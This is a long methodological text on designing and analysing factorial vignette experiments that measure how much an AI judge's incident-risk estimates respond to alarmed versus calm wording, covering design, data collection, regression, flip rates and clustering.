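A fractional factorial design uses a chosen subset of the possible combinations. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* (Wright-Hughes, Willis and colleagues, 2022) tested six optional changes to reports to British health services on how well they meet clinical standards. It used 32 of the 64 combinations, partly because a full design would have required building and verifying all 64 for each of five national audits.

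The researcher chooses such a half by coding each feature as +1 if present and −1 if absent, then keeping the versions whose codes multiply to +1. If the number of features is even, these are the versions in which an even number of features are present. This leaves eight of the 16 incident reports, one for each combination of facts.

| Data exposed | Access unauthorised | Uncontained after an hour | Tone of the version kept |
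|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Calm |
| Yes | No | No | Alarmed |
| No | Yes | No | Alarmed |
| No | No | Yes | Alarmed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Calm |
| Yes | No | Yes | Calm |
| No | Yes | Yes | Calm |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alarmed |

Each feature is still present in half of the versions and uncorrelated with every other feature, but the researcher is less able to estimate interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the forecaster responds more to alarm when data has been exposed. In the two alarmed reports with exposed data, unauthorised access and slow containment are either both present or both absent. In the two calm reports with exposed data, exactly one of them is present. An extra response to alarm combined with exposure would look exactly like an extra response to unauthorised access combined with slow containment. Statisticians call such effects aliased,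 and no analysis of these eight reports can separate them.

With six factors, a half fraction does less harm. Each main effect (the average effect of one feature) is aliased with the interaction among the other five features, each two-way interaction with a four-way one, and three-way interactions with one another in pairs. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)*, a protocol for a trial of HIV care, sets out the principle of aliasing the effects of interest with effects that are probably small; five-way interactions probably are. But with only four factors, the half fraction aliases two-way interactions with each other, so a tone test could not clearly show whether tone matters more when the facts are weak, which is one of the things it should find out.

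A quarter fraction of the six-factor design has the same problem. Its 16 versions allow 16 separate estimates. The overall average and six main effects use seven, which leaves nine for 15 two-way interactions. Wright-Hughes and colleagues rejected a quarter fraction for this reason, and their results suggest they were right. None of the six changes had an independent effect on readers' intention to follow the clinical standard, but some combinations mattered. For example, adding a graph and adding links to optional detail worked against each other.

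Extra answers from an AI judge usually cost little, so using all 16 versions is better for the core of the incident test. A half fraction starts to make sense at six factors if somebody has to read and check every text.

Researchers who let software choose the fraction should inspect the list of aliased effects. In Verneuer-Emre and colleagues' issue, Julia Kleinewiese used a standard package to pick 16 of 256 vignettes. The package's label for the designs implied that no main effects were aliased with two-way interactions, but Kleinewiese found that some were.

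### Combinations that make little sense

A full factorial design can include impossible cases. If the number of bank records lost were a separate factor, some vignettes would report 9,000 lost records from a folder of blank forms. Treischl and Wolbring give the example of a professor without a school degree, and report that human respondents stop paying attention to such cases or stop taking the survey seriously. A language model might instead treat the impossible detail as a typing error and judge a corrected version of the case.

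The best way to avoid impossible combinations is to restructure the factors. For example, exposure could have three levels: no records, 2,000 records and 9,000 records. The researcher can also write the base incident so that combinations that seem strange at first are plausible. The example uses a public link because a contractor with permission to open a folder can still share it by mistake. If neither approach works, the researcher has to delete the impossible versions.

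The researcher should delete only impossible combinations, though. A frantic report about blank forms is unusual, but 10 of the archive's 50 reports without exposed data had an alarmed tone, and such cases show most clearly whether a judge follows tone. Removing the four versions with an alarmed tone and no exposed data would leave 12 of the 16, with a correlation of 0.5 between alarm and exposure. The researcher could no longer tell whether alarm matters when no data has been exposed.

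D-efficiency, a common quality score, would not reveal the problem. It runs from 0 to 100 and rises as factors become less correlated and their levels more evenly represented. Survey methodologists generally regard a score above 90 as sufficient, and the damaged set of 12 scores just over 90 for estimating main effects.

### Separable cues and typical cases

Brunswik objected to factorial designs because they break up the natural combinations of cues. But when Dhami and colleagues reviewed 42 studies in his tradition that used invented cases, they found that 33 had factorial designs. None of the 33 screened out unrealistic cases.

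It is less clear how often this distorts the weights. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared policies captured from representative and unrepresentative cases, and six of them reported differences. In one of the six, livestock experts seemed to use 9 to 11 cues to judge 64 invented pigs, but fewer than three to judge real pigs from eight photographs. However, a regression on eight cases can hardly detect more than a few cues. In another, students weighted two features of cars differently in the two conditions, but both sets of weights predicted their ratings of further cars equally well.

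There is better evidence that the choice of cases affects error rates. Dhami and colleagues describe a study by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues in which people compared randomly drawn German cities. The participants got 71.7% of the answers right and were 70.8% confident on average. On a selected set of general-knowledge questions, they got 52.9% right and were 66.7% confident. The same people could look well calibrated or overconfident, depending on how the researchers picked the questions.

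When features interact, a cue's average weight also depends on the mix of cases. A second forecaster might add 16 points for alarm when no data has been exposed and 4 points when it has. Across the balanced vignettes, it would add 10 on average, the same as the original forecaster. If the company started logging minor incidents, so that only one report in five involved exposed data, the average would rise to 13.6.

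De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, show how much results can depend on how often each combination of features appears. They re-analysed an experiment in which Americans chose between fictitious political candidates with 13 varying features. When every combination was equally likely, being a woman made almost no difference to a congressional candidate's support (−0.09 percentage points). When they matched the profiles to actual members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. Of the political science articles they reviewed, 88% used equal proportions. They add that removing absurd profiles does not solve the problem, because the remaining profiles can still appear in the wrong proportions.

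They suggest either drawing the cases in realistic proportions from the start, or keeping the balanced cases, estimating the pairwise interactions, and averaging the effects using the real proportions. The second method is less precise, but it suits the incident test because one set of vignettes can serve several companies with different inboxes.

Reweighting cannot restore details that the vignettes never contained, so the safest plan is a test in two parts. In the first, the researcher uses the balanced vignettes to estimate the weights and interactions. In the second, the researcher draws a random sample of real reports from the archive and writes a calm and an alarmed version of each, with the facts unchanged. Because each report appears in both tones, tone is unrelated to the facts, and the reports keep their natural combinations of facts and their incidental details. The average difference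 between the forecaster's answers to the two versions estimates the effect of tone in the company's own mix of cases. The forecaster also judges the unedited originals, and the researcher compares those answers with the investigators' findings to get a realistic error rate.

Researchers can check the two parts against each other. If the weights from the vignettes predict the forecaster's answers to the real reports, the vignettes were probably realistic enough. If the weights don't predict those answers, the forecaster is using something the vignettes left out. Dhami and colleagues note that methodologists often recommend this kind of cross-validation but researchers rarely do it.

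Real reports often mix emotion and fact, so in the second part an editor may be unable to write a calm version of some of them without losing information. Dropping those reports makes the sample less representative, so the researcher should say how many were dropped and what they had in common.

### Checking and freezing the texts

A manipulation check tests whether a rewrite changed the intended feature and left the others alone. For the incident reports, readers who do not know the purpose of the test each see one version. They rate how alarmed the writer sounds, then answer factual questions about what was in the folder, whether the contractor had permission and how long the account stayed open. The alarm ratings should differ clearly between the versions, but the factual answers should not. If readers of the alarmed version more often remember the account as open all day, the word "agonising"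 is changing the facts they take from the report as well as its tone. Readers can also rate how believable the report is.

A language model can check all 768 texts in an afternoon, but people are better at noticing when a report doesn't sound like something a colleague would write. The checking model should be different from the one under test, and people should review a sample of its answers because it may still share some of the tested model's habits.

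The tested model should not write its own vignettes. The forecaster in the example associates alarmed wording with larger losses. If it wrote the alarmed versions, it might add hints of larger losses and then respond to those hints when judging the reports. This would look like a strong response to tone, even though the facts had changed too. The model might also miss the hints if it checked the texts. Even without any hints, it would probably choose words that it treats as alarming, which may not be the words that frightened employees use. And if the researcher compares several models, only one of them would be judging texts it wrote.

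People can write the texts, or a model that isn't being tested can draft them for people to edit. If the budget allows only model-written text, the researcher can use two models as writers and check whether the effect of tone depends on which one wrote the report.

The last step is to freeze the set. The researcher saves every text in a dated file with its base incident, levels and paraphrase number, along with a list of deleted combinations and the reasons for deleting them. Any later correction to a fact sentence creates a new version of the test, and the researcher has to run the judge again on all the affected texts. This record should be public. Treischl and Wolbring found that a growing number of factorial surveys didn't explain how the researchers had selected their vignettes, which they called "alarming". Because published vignettes can end up in the training data of the next language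 model, the company can publish the design and a few sample reports at once and release the remaining texts when it no longer needs them for testing.

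## Collecting the AI's judgments

Once the vignettes are final, the researcher runs the forecaster on them. Its answers should match those it would give in actual use, and only the vignette should change between calls.

### One vignette per call

Putting many reports into one prompt and asking for a list of answers is the cheapest way to collect hundreds of judgments, but the model then writes each answer after reading all the other reports and its own earlier answers. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave five small open models the same 2,000 items in different random batches of 25. On two of the tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers, changing the batch changed 11% to 22% of the decisions, although the models' overall agreement with human labels barely changed. One model marked a student's answer correct when it saw the answer alone, but only partly correct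 in two of three batches. Somewhat larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions.

Judging several reports in one conversation causes a similar problem, because earlier answers can affect later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models a history of questions and answers in which 90% of the answers were "yes" or 90% were "no". The history changed the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. That is about half of what alarmed wording adds to the invented forecaster's estimate. Each vignette should therefore have its own call, with no memory of the others. If the company sends reports in batches, the test is worth running both with separate calls and with batches, because the company acts on the batched answers.

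Earlier scores can also influence the AI's judgments. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests what happens when an earlier judge's score stays in the prompt as metadata. An incident system that adds a severity score to every report creates the same situation, so the researcher should give the calm and alarmed versions the same severity score.

### Settings and running order

The test should use the company's exact instructions and the software that normally surrounds the model. A vignette in the usual format is also harder for the model to distinguish from a real case.

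A model's name isn't enough to identify it, because providers offer general names that can point to a new version without notice. Temkit found that some current models had no dated name to use instead. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends recording the exact version and access date and keeping every prompt and answer, since behaviour can change even under a fixed name. The surrounding software can change too. Jhang (2026) had to discard a partial trial run for *Hearsay or Fact?* because the program that called the models updated itself partway through.

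The running order therefore matters even when every call is independent. If the researcher ran all the calm reports on Monday and all the alarmed ones on Tuesday, a model update on Monday night would look like an effect of tone. Shuffling the vignettes spreads any such change over both versions.

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Setting it to zero makes answers more repeatable, but Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. A model that is only slightly more likely to choose one answer will then give that answer every time. It is usually best to keep the temperature and reasoning setting the company uses. The reasoning setting controls how much the model works through before answering.

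### Probabilities and verdicts

Suppose the company escalates every incident with an estimate of at least 50%. The forecaster's captured policy gives estimates for eight pairs of reports, each pair presenting the same facts in a calm and an alarmed version. Alarm raises the estimate by 10 points in every pair, but it changes the verdict in only two, where the estimate rises from 40% to 50% and from 45% to 55%. With a threshold of 45%, one verdict changes, and with 90%, none does. The flip rate therefore depends on how many cases lie near the threshold as well as on how much the judge responds to tone.

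Verdicts can also make a small effect look large. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, a change of context that contributes 1% of the variation in the underlying scores flips 4.5% of decisions when the threshold is at the median. The researcher should collect probabilities and apply the company's threshold afterwards. If the judge normally gives only a verdict, the researcher should also ask for only a verdict in some calls, because asking for a number may change how the model judges.

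Probabilities near 0% or 100% can hide the effect of tone. If the forecaster gives a calm report 98%, an alarmed tone can add at most two points, and a researcher might conclude that tone hardly matters. Rounding causes a milder version of this problem, because a model that would go from 71% to 74% may output 70% both times.

### "You learned" and "someone said"

Jhang's study measured both crowding and the effect of wording. It used 240 premise-hypothesis pairs from an existing dataset. Each premise was a photo caption, and for each pair people had written one sentence that made the hypothesis more likely and another that made it less likely. The models first estimated the probability of the hypothesis from the caption alone. In separate calls, they estimated it again with one of the sentences added, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

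Jhang ran 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and software. Two configurations, run on a local computer, judged all 240 pairs, and the other 13 judged 120. The main measure, movement, is the average shift in the direction the added sentence should push the estimate. It equals half the gap between the estimates after the strengthening and weakening sentences.

Estimates from all 15 configurations moved in the right direction after "you learned", by 16.1 to 28.9 points. After "someone said", the estimates from 13 of them moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less. The results for the first seven configurations also include a version in which the models gave five weighted estimates instead of one.

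| Model | Movement after "you learned" (points) | Reduction with "someone said" (points) | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Change in movement with five estimates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (local) | 18.6 | 2.0 | 30% | 4% | −7.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B (local) | 20.0 | 4.8 | 42% | 5% | −13.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 25% | 14% | −2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 (unclear) | 14% | 4% | −2.3 |
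| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 24% | 18% | +0.5 (unclear) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 39% | 23% | −2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 32% | 23% | −3.7 |

(Extreme answers are those of 5% or less or 95% or more.)

Hearsay weakened the evidence and, in all seven of these configurations, also made the models more likely to move in the wrong direction. For one photo of two college football players, a Gemma model (not in the table) gave an initial estimate of 80%. Its estimate dropped to 0% when it was told as fact that the players were all ten years old, but rose to 100% when someone merely said so, apparently because it treated the claim as absurd. Many of the smaller reversals are probably noise, since the "before" and "after" estimates come from separate calls.

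The dataset records which way each sentence should push the estimate, but not how far. Jhang also had no human probabilities for the same questions and no later outcome to check, so we can't tell whether a movement of 28.9 points is better or worse than one of 16.1. The wording effect may not be a mistake, because "someone said" is a source label, and a sensible reader gives anonymous hearsay less weight than an established fact. How much less depends on how often such claims turn out to be true. A company could check that in its own archive, but nobody can check it for these captions.

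The five-estimate format is one attempt to keep answers from clustering at the ends of the probability scale. The model lists five probabilities and assigns each a weight, and the researcher takes the weighted average. Extreme answers became less common in all 15 configurations, but OLMo-2's answers also became about two-thirds less responsive to the evidence. In a follow-up, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), Jhang used problems with a known correct probability. Asking for weights as well as five estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

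In a tone test, this format could make a judge look resistant to an alarming tone when it had become less responsive to everything. The positive controls would reveal this. A safer remedy for crowding is to try out the vignettes on a few calls and choose facts that put most answers between about 10% and 90%.

### The tone of the instructions

The tone of the instructions is separate from the tone of the material to be judged, such as an alarmed report, and mixing up the two would confuse the result. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, varied only the tone of the instructions. Eight models rated how relevant 3,498 passages were to search queries. The rating rules stayed the same, character for character, while the text around them had five levels of politeness, from rude to extremely deferential, with three wordings of each.

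Most of the models' scores changed little with the tone of the wording, but DeepSeek V4 Flash became stricter under both the rudest and the most deferential wording. This improved its agreement with human raters because it had been too lenient, but the same shift would have reduced agreement for a judge that was already strict. Across the models, tone affected how high the scores were more than the quality of the resulting rankings. One deferential wording also sharply reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with the raters, while two equally polite ones did not, so a researcher who tested only one wording per level of politeness could have wrongly attributed the drop to politeness itself.

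The manipulation did not perfectly isolate tone, as Zhang and Li acknowledge. One rude version told the model, "Don't waste my time with explanations", which is an instruction about the answer as well as an insult.

If curt instructions lowered all the forecaster's estimates by five points, the difference between calm and alarmed reports would stay the same. A uniform shift like this would matter only where it pushed estimates up against 0 or 100, or across the company's threshold. The incident test should therefore keep the company's instructions fixed and vary tone only inside the reports. Adding "assess this calmly" to the prompt might reduce sensitivity to tone, but the researcher would have to test that separately.

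### Rating scales and alternative prompts

The choice of scale matters when judges give ratings rather than probabilities, as many do. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four scales into 120 judge designs, each of which rated how toxic some sentences were and how positive others were. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the designs' average ratings were typically 0.11 points from the human average, but changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. This was mainly due to a scale from −3 to 3, on which the judges overrated toxicity, probably because they took zero to mean "neutral" rather than the middle of the range. Ratings on scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 were slightly closer to the human ratings than those on the coarser scales, which is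 a further reason to ask for a percentage.

In a second task, 60 judge designs checked exam answers against the verified solutions. Their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%, by a standard that partly relied on the judges' own majority verdict, and was about the same at low and medium reasoning effort. The kinds of mistakes they made varied much more. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest, so two judges with the same score can still need quite different corrections.

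So many designs are reasonable that a researcher who tries enough of them can find almost any result. Vaccaro showed this with anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. Depending on which three models a researcher picked, they could have reported a consistent human-like bias or none.

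A specification curve guards against this. The researcher lists the defensible versions in advance, runs them all, and plots the estimates from smallest to largest alongside the choices behind each. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, by Crainic, Yee and Koh, used 600 specifications for six models that simulated American survey respondents. On three questions, the gap between the political parties was in the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 2.5 times as much variance as any other choice, including the model. On the other two questions, the model mattered most.

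Researchers usually choose a prompt with less evidence than a curve like this. According to *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), they tend to justify the choice by citing guidelines for human raters, earlier papers or a small trial, and a trial can only find the best of the few prompts it tests.

For the incident forecaster, the company probably needs only about five paraphrases of the instructions rather than a curve, unless it is also choosing between models. It uses one prompt, so the result for that prompt answers its immediate question. The paraphrases show whether that result would hold if somebody edited the instructions. Messing requires such variants to keep the same task, rating rules and answer format, since otherwise they measure something else. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice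 of judge model for 44%. Another 12% came from wording affecting some judges differently from others.

Vaccaro argues that registering a plan in advance is useful even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, though some researchers think it is pointless. The low cost makes it easier to keep trying prompts until one gives the desired answer, Vaccaro says, and the published paper will not show the failures. The company's plan should specify the model, the prompts, the number of calls, the largest effect the company would treat as negligible, and how many prompts the researcher tried beforehand.

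### Refusals and unusable answers

Some calls will produce a refusal, an essay without a number, or two numbers. Suppose the forecaster answers all 240 calls with calm reports, averaging 40%, but refuses 12 of the 240 calls with alarmed reports and averages 50% on the other 228. The alarmed average over all 240 calls would be 47.5% if the missing answers were all 0%, and 52.5% if they were all 100%, so the effect of alarm is between 7.5 and 12.5 points. The refusals are also a result, because alarmed wording made the forecaster less likely to answer. The researcher should report them separately for each tone and each combination of facts.

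Missing answers can make a small effect uncertain. In Temkit's study, the program that extracted verdicts could not read 7% of the responses. When Temkit filled these gaps with whatever answers would most weaken the finding, the standardised effect shrank from 0.17 to 0.025. An earlier version of the program had recognised "no" more easily than "yes", which also made the effect look smaller. One of Jhang's configurations lacked only 10 of 1,400 answers, but under the worst-case assumption about those 10, it was unclear whether asking for five estimates had reduced its movement.

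Jhang's rule for unreadable answers is worth copying. The researcher repeats the call once, keeps the first valid answer, and records the answer as missing if neither call produces one. Repeating the call until the model gives a number would hide the refusals. Jhang also revised the rules for reading answers after seeing formatting errors in trial runs, but did so without looking at the probabilities, so the revision could not favour a particular result.

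### More incidents or more repeats

A model can give different answers to the same report. In Jhang's study, two identical calls to the local Qwen3 model differed by 9.6 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.5. Suppose the forecaster is equally noisy, and that the effect of alarm varies across base incidents with a standard deviation of 6 points, perhaps because alarm matters more for a stolen laptop than for a misdirected email.

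With equal numbers of calm and alarmed calls, the standard error of the average tone effect is

√(6² ÷ number of incidents + 4 × 8.5² ÷ number of calls)

The first term comes from differences between incidents, and only more incidents can reduce it. The second comes from noise between calls, and with a budget of 480 calls, it is the same however the researcher divides them among incidents.

| Use of 480 calls | Standard error for incidents in general (points) |
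|---|---|
| 1 incident, 16 versions, 30 calls each | 6.0 |
| 10 incidents, 16 versions, 3 calls each | 2.0 |
| 30 incidents, 16 versions, 1 call each | 1.3 |
| 60 incidents, 8 versions, 1 call each | 1.1 |

In the first plan, the standard error for the single incident is only about 0.8, so an estimated effect of 10 points would have an interval of roughly 8.5 to 11.5. That interval applies only to the incident with the contractor and the shared folder. The effect for a stolen laptop might be 4 points or 16, and the data would not show it. With 30 incidents, the interval is wider, at about 7 to 13, but it applies to incidents like those in the sample. The 60-incident plan, which uses half fractions, is slightly more precise than the 30-incident plan, but each incident provides less information about how tone and facts interact.

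In its guidance on AI benchmarks, NIST, the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov's summary.

Doubling the number of calls to 960 would lower the standard error from 1.3 to 1.2 if the extra calls repeated the same 30 incidents, and to 0.9 if they covered 30 new ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports the same pattern for maths problems generated from templates. With 20 templates, going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation of a model's score by about 2%. Repeats of a single item can be even less useful. For the most consistent model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item carried about as much information as 1.12 independent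 ones, and going to twenty added almost nothing.

Some repeats are still necessary, because without them the researcher cannot tell noise from real differences between incidents. The two standard deviations also vary between models. GPT-6.1 Sol's repeated answers in Jhang's study differed by only 2.3 points on average, so one call per version would be enough for a forecaster like that. *How Many Sources* recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources and several problems from each, which here would mean 15 base incidents with a few repeated calls for each. The main test should then use different incidents, since the researcher has already seen how the forecaster responds to the first 15.

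## Estimating how much each feature moves the judgment

So far the example has assumed that alarmed wording adds 10 points to every estimate. The test replaces this assumption with a measurement. Suppose the researcher runs all 16 versions of 30 base incidents, with one call each, and fits a regression to the 480 answers. In percentage points, the result is

probability = 18 + 34 × exposed + 15 × unauthorised + 10 × uncontained + 12 × alarmed − 8 × (exposed and alarmed)

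Each term is 1 or 0 as before, and the last is 1 only for alarmed reports of exposed data. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a review of five decades of lens-model studies, adds an error term to this kind of equation. The error term covers whatever the equation misses, such as random variation between calls and the details of particular incidents.

### Average effects and interactions

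The equation gives these estimates for the eight combinations of facts.

| Data exposed | Access unauthorised | Uncontained after an hour | Calm | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 18% | 30% |
| No | No | Yes | 28% | 40% |
| No | Yes | No | 33% | 45% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 43% | 55% |
| Yes | No | No | 52% | 56% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 62% | 66% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 71% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 77% | 81% |

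Alarm adds 12 points in the first four rows but 12 − 8 = 4 points in the last four, so tone and exposure interact. Half the versions have exposed data, so the average effect of alarm is (12 + 4) ÷ 2 = 8 points. Exposure adds 34 points to a calm report and 26 to an alarmed one, or 30 on average. Unauthorised access and slow containment have no interactions in this equation, so their average effects are 15 and 10 points.

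The researcher should report the 12 and the 4 as well as the 8, because the first two show that the forecaster relies on tone mostly when the strongest fact is missing. Those are the reports where someone could most easily raise a false alarm on purpose.

Interactions are harder to estimate than average effects, and a large one in a small trial may not replicate. A pilot for *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which tests how language models weigh signs that evidence is reliable, found a large interaction between the quality of sources and their independence. The main study did not confirm it in any of the five models for which it could estimate the effect, and adding interactions to the regression hardly improved its predictions of new answers. It is best to name the one or two interactions that matter before collecting the data. For a tone test, the obvious one to name is the interaction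 between tone and the strongest fact.

### Shares of variance

Researchers often report how much of the variance in the judgments each feature explains. A feature present in half of the versions adds the square of half its average effect to the variance. Exposure adds 15² = 225, unauthorised access 7.5² = 56.25, slow containment 5² = 25 and alarm 4² = 16. The interaction adds another 4, so the variance between versions is 326.25. Tone and its interaction account for 20 of that, or about 6%.

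That figure makes tone look less important than it is, partly because squaring exaggerates differences. Exposure moves the estimate nearly four times as much as alarm does but explains 14 times as much variance. At the company's threshold of 50%, tone reverses the verdict in one of the eight rows. When an intruder got into a folder of blank forms and stayed for three hours, the estimate is 43% if the report is calm and 55% if it is alarmed. If most of a company's incidents were like that one, tone would determine most of the verdicts.

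A feature's share of variance also depends on which levels the researcher chose, so a researcher could make tone look harmless by choosing more dramatic facts. Suppose the exposed folder had held customers' first names instead of their bank details, and exposure had raised the estimate by 10 points on average instead of 30. The share for tone and its interaction would rise from 6% to 16%, even though the forecaster responded to tone as before.

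An attribute's weight should increase with the range of values it takes. But in the two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the weights people gave when asked directly how important an attribute was did not change with its range. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* instead recommends the raw regression weight, which is the expected change in the rating when the cue changes by one unit. Unlike most other indices, it stays the same when the correlations between cues change.

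The raw weight of 8 points is easier to interpret when compared with the effect of a fact. Alarmed wording moves this forecaster about half as much as unauthorised access does (8 points against 15). The ratio is four-fifths in reports without exposed data and about a quarter in reports with it. These ratios also depend on the chosen levels, but each compares the wording with a specific fact, so a manager can decide whether half the effect of unauthorised access is too much for a few adjectives.

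### When effects cancel out

Tone can change individual estimates even when its average effect is zero. If an alarmed tone raised the estimate by 8 points for stolen laptops and lowered it by 8 for misdirected emails, the average over equal numbers of both would be zero, but every estimate would be wrong by 8 points. The researcher should look at the effect in each base incident and at how widely those effects vary.

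Averaging over models can hide just as much. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, the order of the evidence shifted one model's judgments by 32 points and another's by 14 points in the opposite direction. In a further experiment on the five-estimate format, Jhang tested, among other things, whether asking for the estimates in ascending order changed how much positive or negative wording mattered. None of the experiment's six main tests showed an effect when the results were pooled over four models. But in Qwen3-8B, the ascending order widened the gap between the two wordings by 4.3 points, more than twice the smallest effect Jhang had decided in advance to care about.

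Flip rates avoid cancellation because they count flips in either direction, but they also include flips that have nothing to do with tone. At temperature 1, the two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had average flip rates of about 14% when nothing had changed. Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate these flips. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) reran identical comparisons ten times at that setting, and the flip rates of four judges ranged from 0.13% to nearly 10%. Most of the flips came from close calls.

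A flip rate needs a baseline, which is how often the judge's verdict changes when it sees an identical input again. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges apply a safety policy to records of AI agents' behaviour. They reworded the policy without changing its meaning, then subtracted the flip rate between identical repeats from the flip rate after rewording.

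| Judge | Flips after rewording | Flips between repeats | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini is steadier than Claude Haiku by the last column, although Claude Haiku looks much steadier by the first. The order reverses because most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips would have happened anyway.

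*The Paradox of Robustness* lacks such a baseline. It reports that emotional stories flipped 2.9% of verdicts and attributes the flips to randomness because they were about equally common in both directions. That could be right, but effects that cancel out would produce the same pattern. In a smaller trial with stories written to be more persuasive, 43% of verdicts flipped while the average hardly moved. Pairing verdicts from unrelated cases would produce a similar flip rate if the approval rate were about 35%, as in the main experiment, so the pairs may have been mismatched.

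Even the excess flip rate can be misleading, because it reflects the square of the change in the chance of escalation. Suppose calls are independent, and the baseline is the average of the flip rates between repeats of the calm report and between repeats of the alarmed one. If the chance of escalation is p for the calm report and q for the alarmed one, the two verdicts differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The baseline is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), so the excess is (q − p)². An alarmed tone that raised the chance of escalation from 40% to 50% would produce an excess of only 1 percentage point, and an excess of 5 points could mean a shift of about 22 points.

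With the noise between calls assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 8.5 points) and a threshold of 50%, the incident forecaster would give different verdicts on the calm and alarmed versions of a report in about 20% of pairs. It would also give different verdicts on identical repeats in about 16% of pairs, a difference of less than 5 percentage points. Yet alarm would raise the share of reports escalated from 47% to 61%, and this change in share is the figure the company needs. Researchers should report it next to any flip rate.

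### Verdicts and choices between pairs

When a judge gives only a verdict, an ordinary regression can predict chances below 0% or above 100%. Logistic regression avoids this by modelling the log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the chance of a given verdict. The same change in log-odds moves the chance by a different number of percentage points depending on where it starts. An increase of 0.5 in the log-odds raises a chance of 50% to 62%, but a chance of 5% only to 8%.

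Whether there is an interaction can therefore depend on the scale. In this case, the forecaster responds less to tone when data has been exposed, even in log-odds. Alarm adds between 0.48 and 0.67 in the four rows without exposed data and between 0.16 and 0.24 in the four with it, so the higher starting estimates for reports of exposed data don't fully explain why alarm adds less to them.

For judges that choose between two texts, the usual measure of a feature's influence is the average marginal component effect, a term from survey research. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that a profile (here, a text) is chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes, including those of the competing profile. The definition assumes that the choice doesn't depend on the order of the profiles or on earlier tasks,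 so the researcher should randomise which text comes first and use a new call for each pair.

Suppose the forecaster had to pick which of two incidents to investigate first and always took the one with the higher estimate. An alarmed tone would raise a report's chance of being picked over one drawn at random from the 16 versions by 12.5 percentage points. Slow containment would raise that chance by the same amount, even though it adds 10 points to the estimate and alarm adds 8. The effects on selection are equal because alarm adds most to reports in the lower half of the range, where it lifts them above more of the other versions. The effect would change with a different set of reports, so any stated effect on choices needs a description of the reports being compared.

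### Clustering by base incident

Of the 480 answers, 16 come from each base incident, and the effect of alarm varies between incidents, so the answers are not independent evidence about tone.

The simplest remedy is to calculate the effect of tone separately for each incident. The effect is the average of the incident's eight alarmed estimates minus the average of its eight calm ones. This gives 30 numbers. Suppose their mean is 8 and their standard deviation is 7.35. The standard error of the mean is then 7.35 ÷ √30 = 1.34, and the 95% interval runs from about 5.4 to 10.6.

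A mixed model does the same thing in a single regression and handles missing answers better. It gives each incident its own baseline, because some incidents are worse than others, and its own tone effect, which varies around the average. It is easy to leave out the varying tone effect by mistake. The model would then still appear to allow for clustering, but its standard error would be about 0.8 instead of 1.34, which is too small for conclusions about incidents in general.

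The choice of items can matter more than the choice of model. In Temkit's study of how earlier answers affect later ones, differences between the 63 items accounted for 6.6% of the variance in measured bias, compared with 2.6% for differences between the 12 models.

Paraphrases form clusters as well. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured the effect of assertive framing with three different wordings and got 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points. The average was 30.4, and resampling both the wordings and the questions gave an interval of 20.7 to 42.0. Three wordings are too few to say much about how large the effect would be with a fourth.

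### Comparing several models

If the company tests several models, it will want to know which responds least to tone. Every model should judge the same vignettes, so that differences between incidents don't affect the comparison. The regression then needs a separate tone effect for each model.

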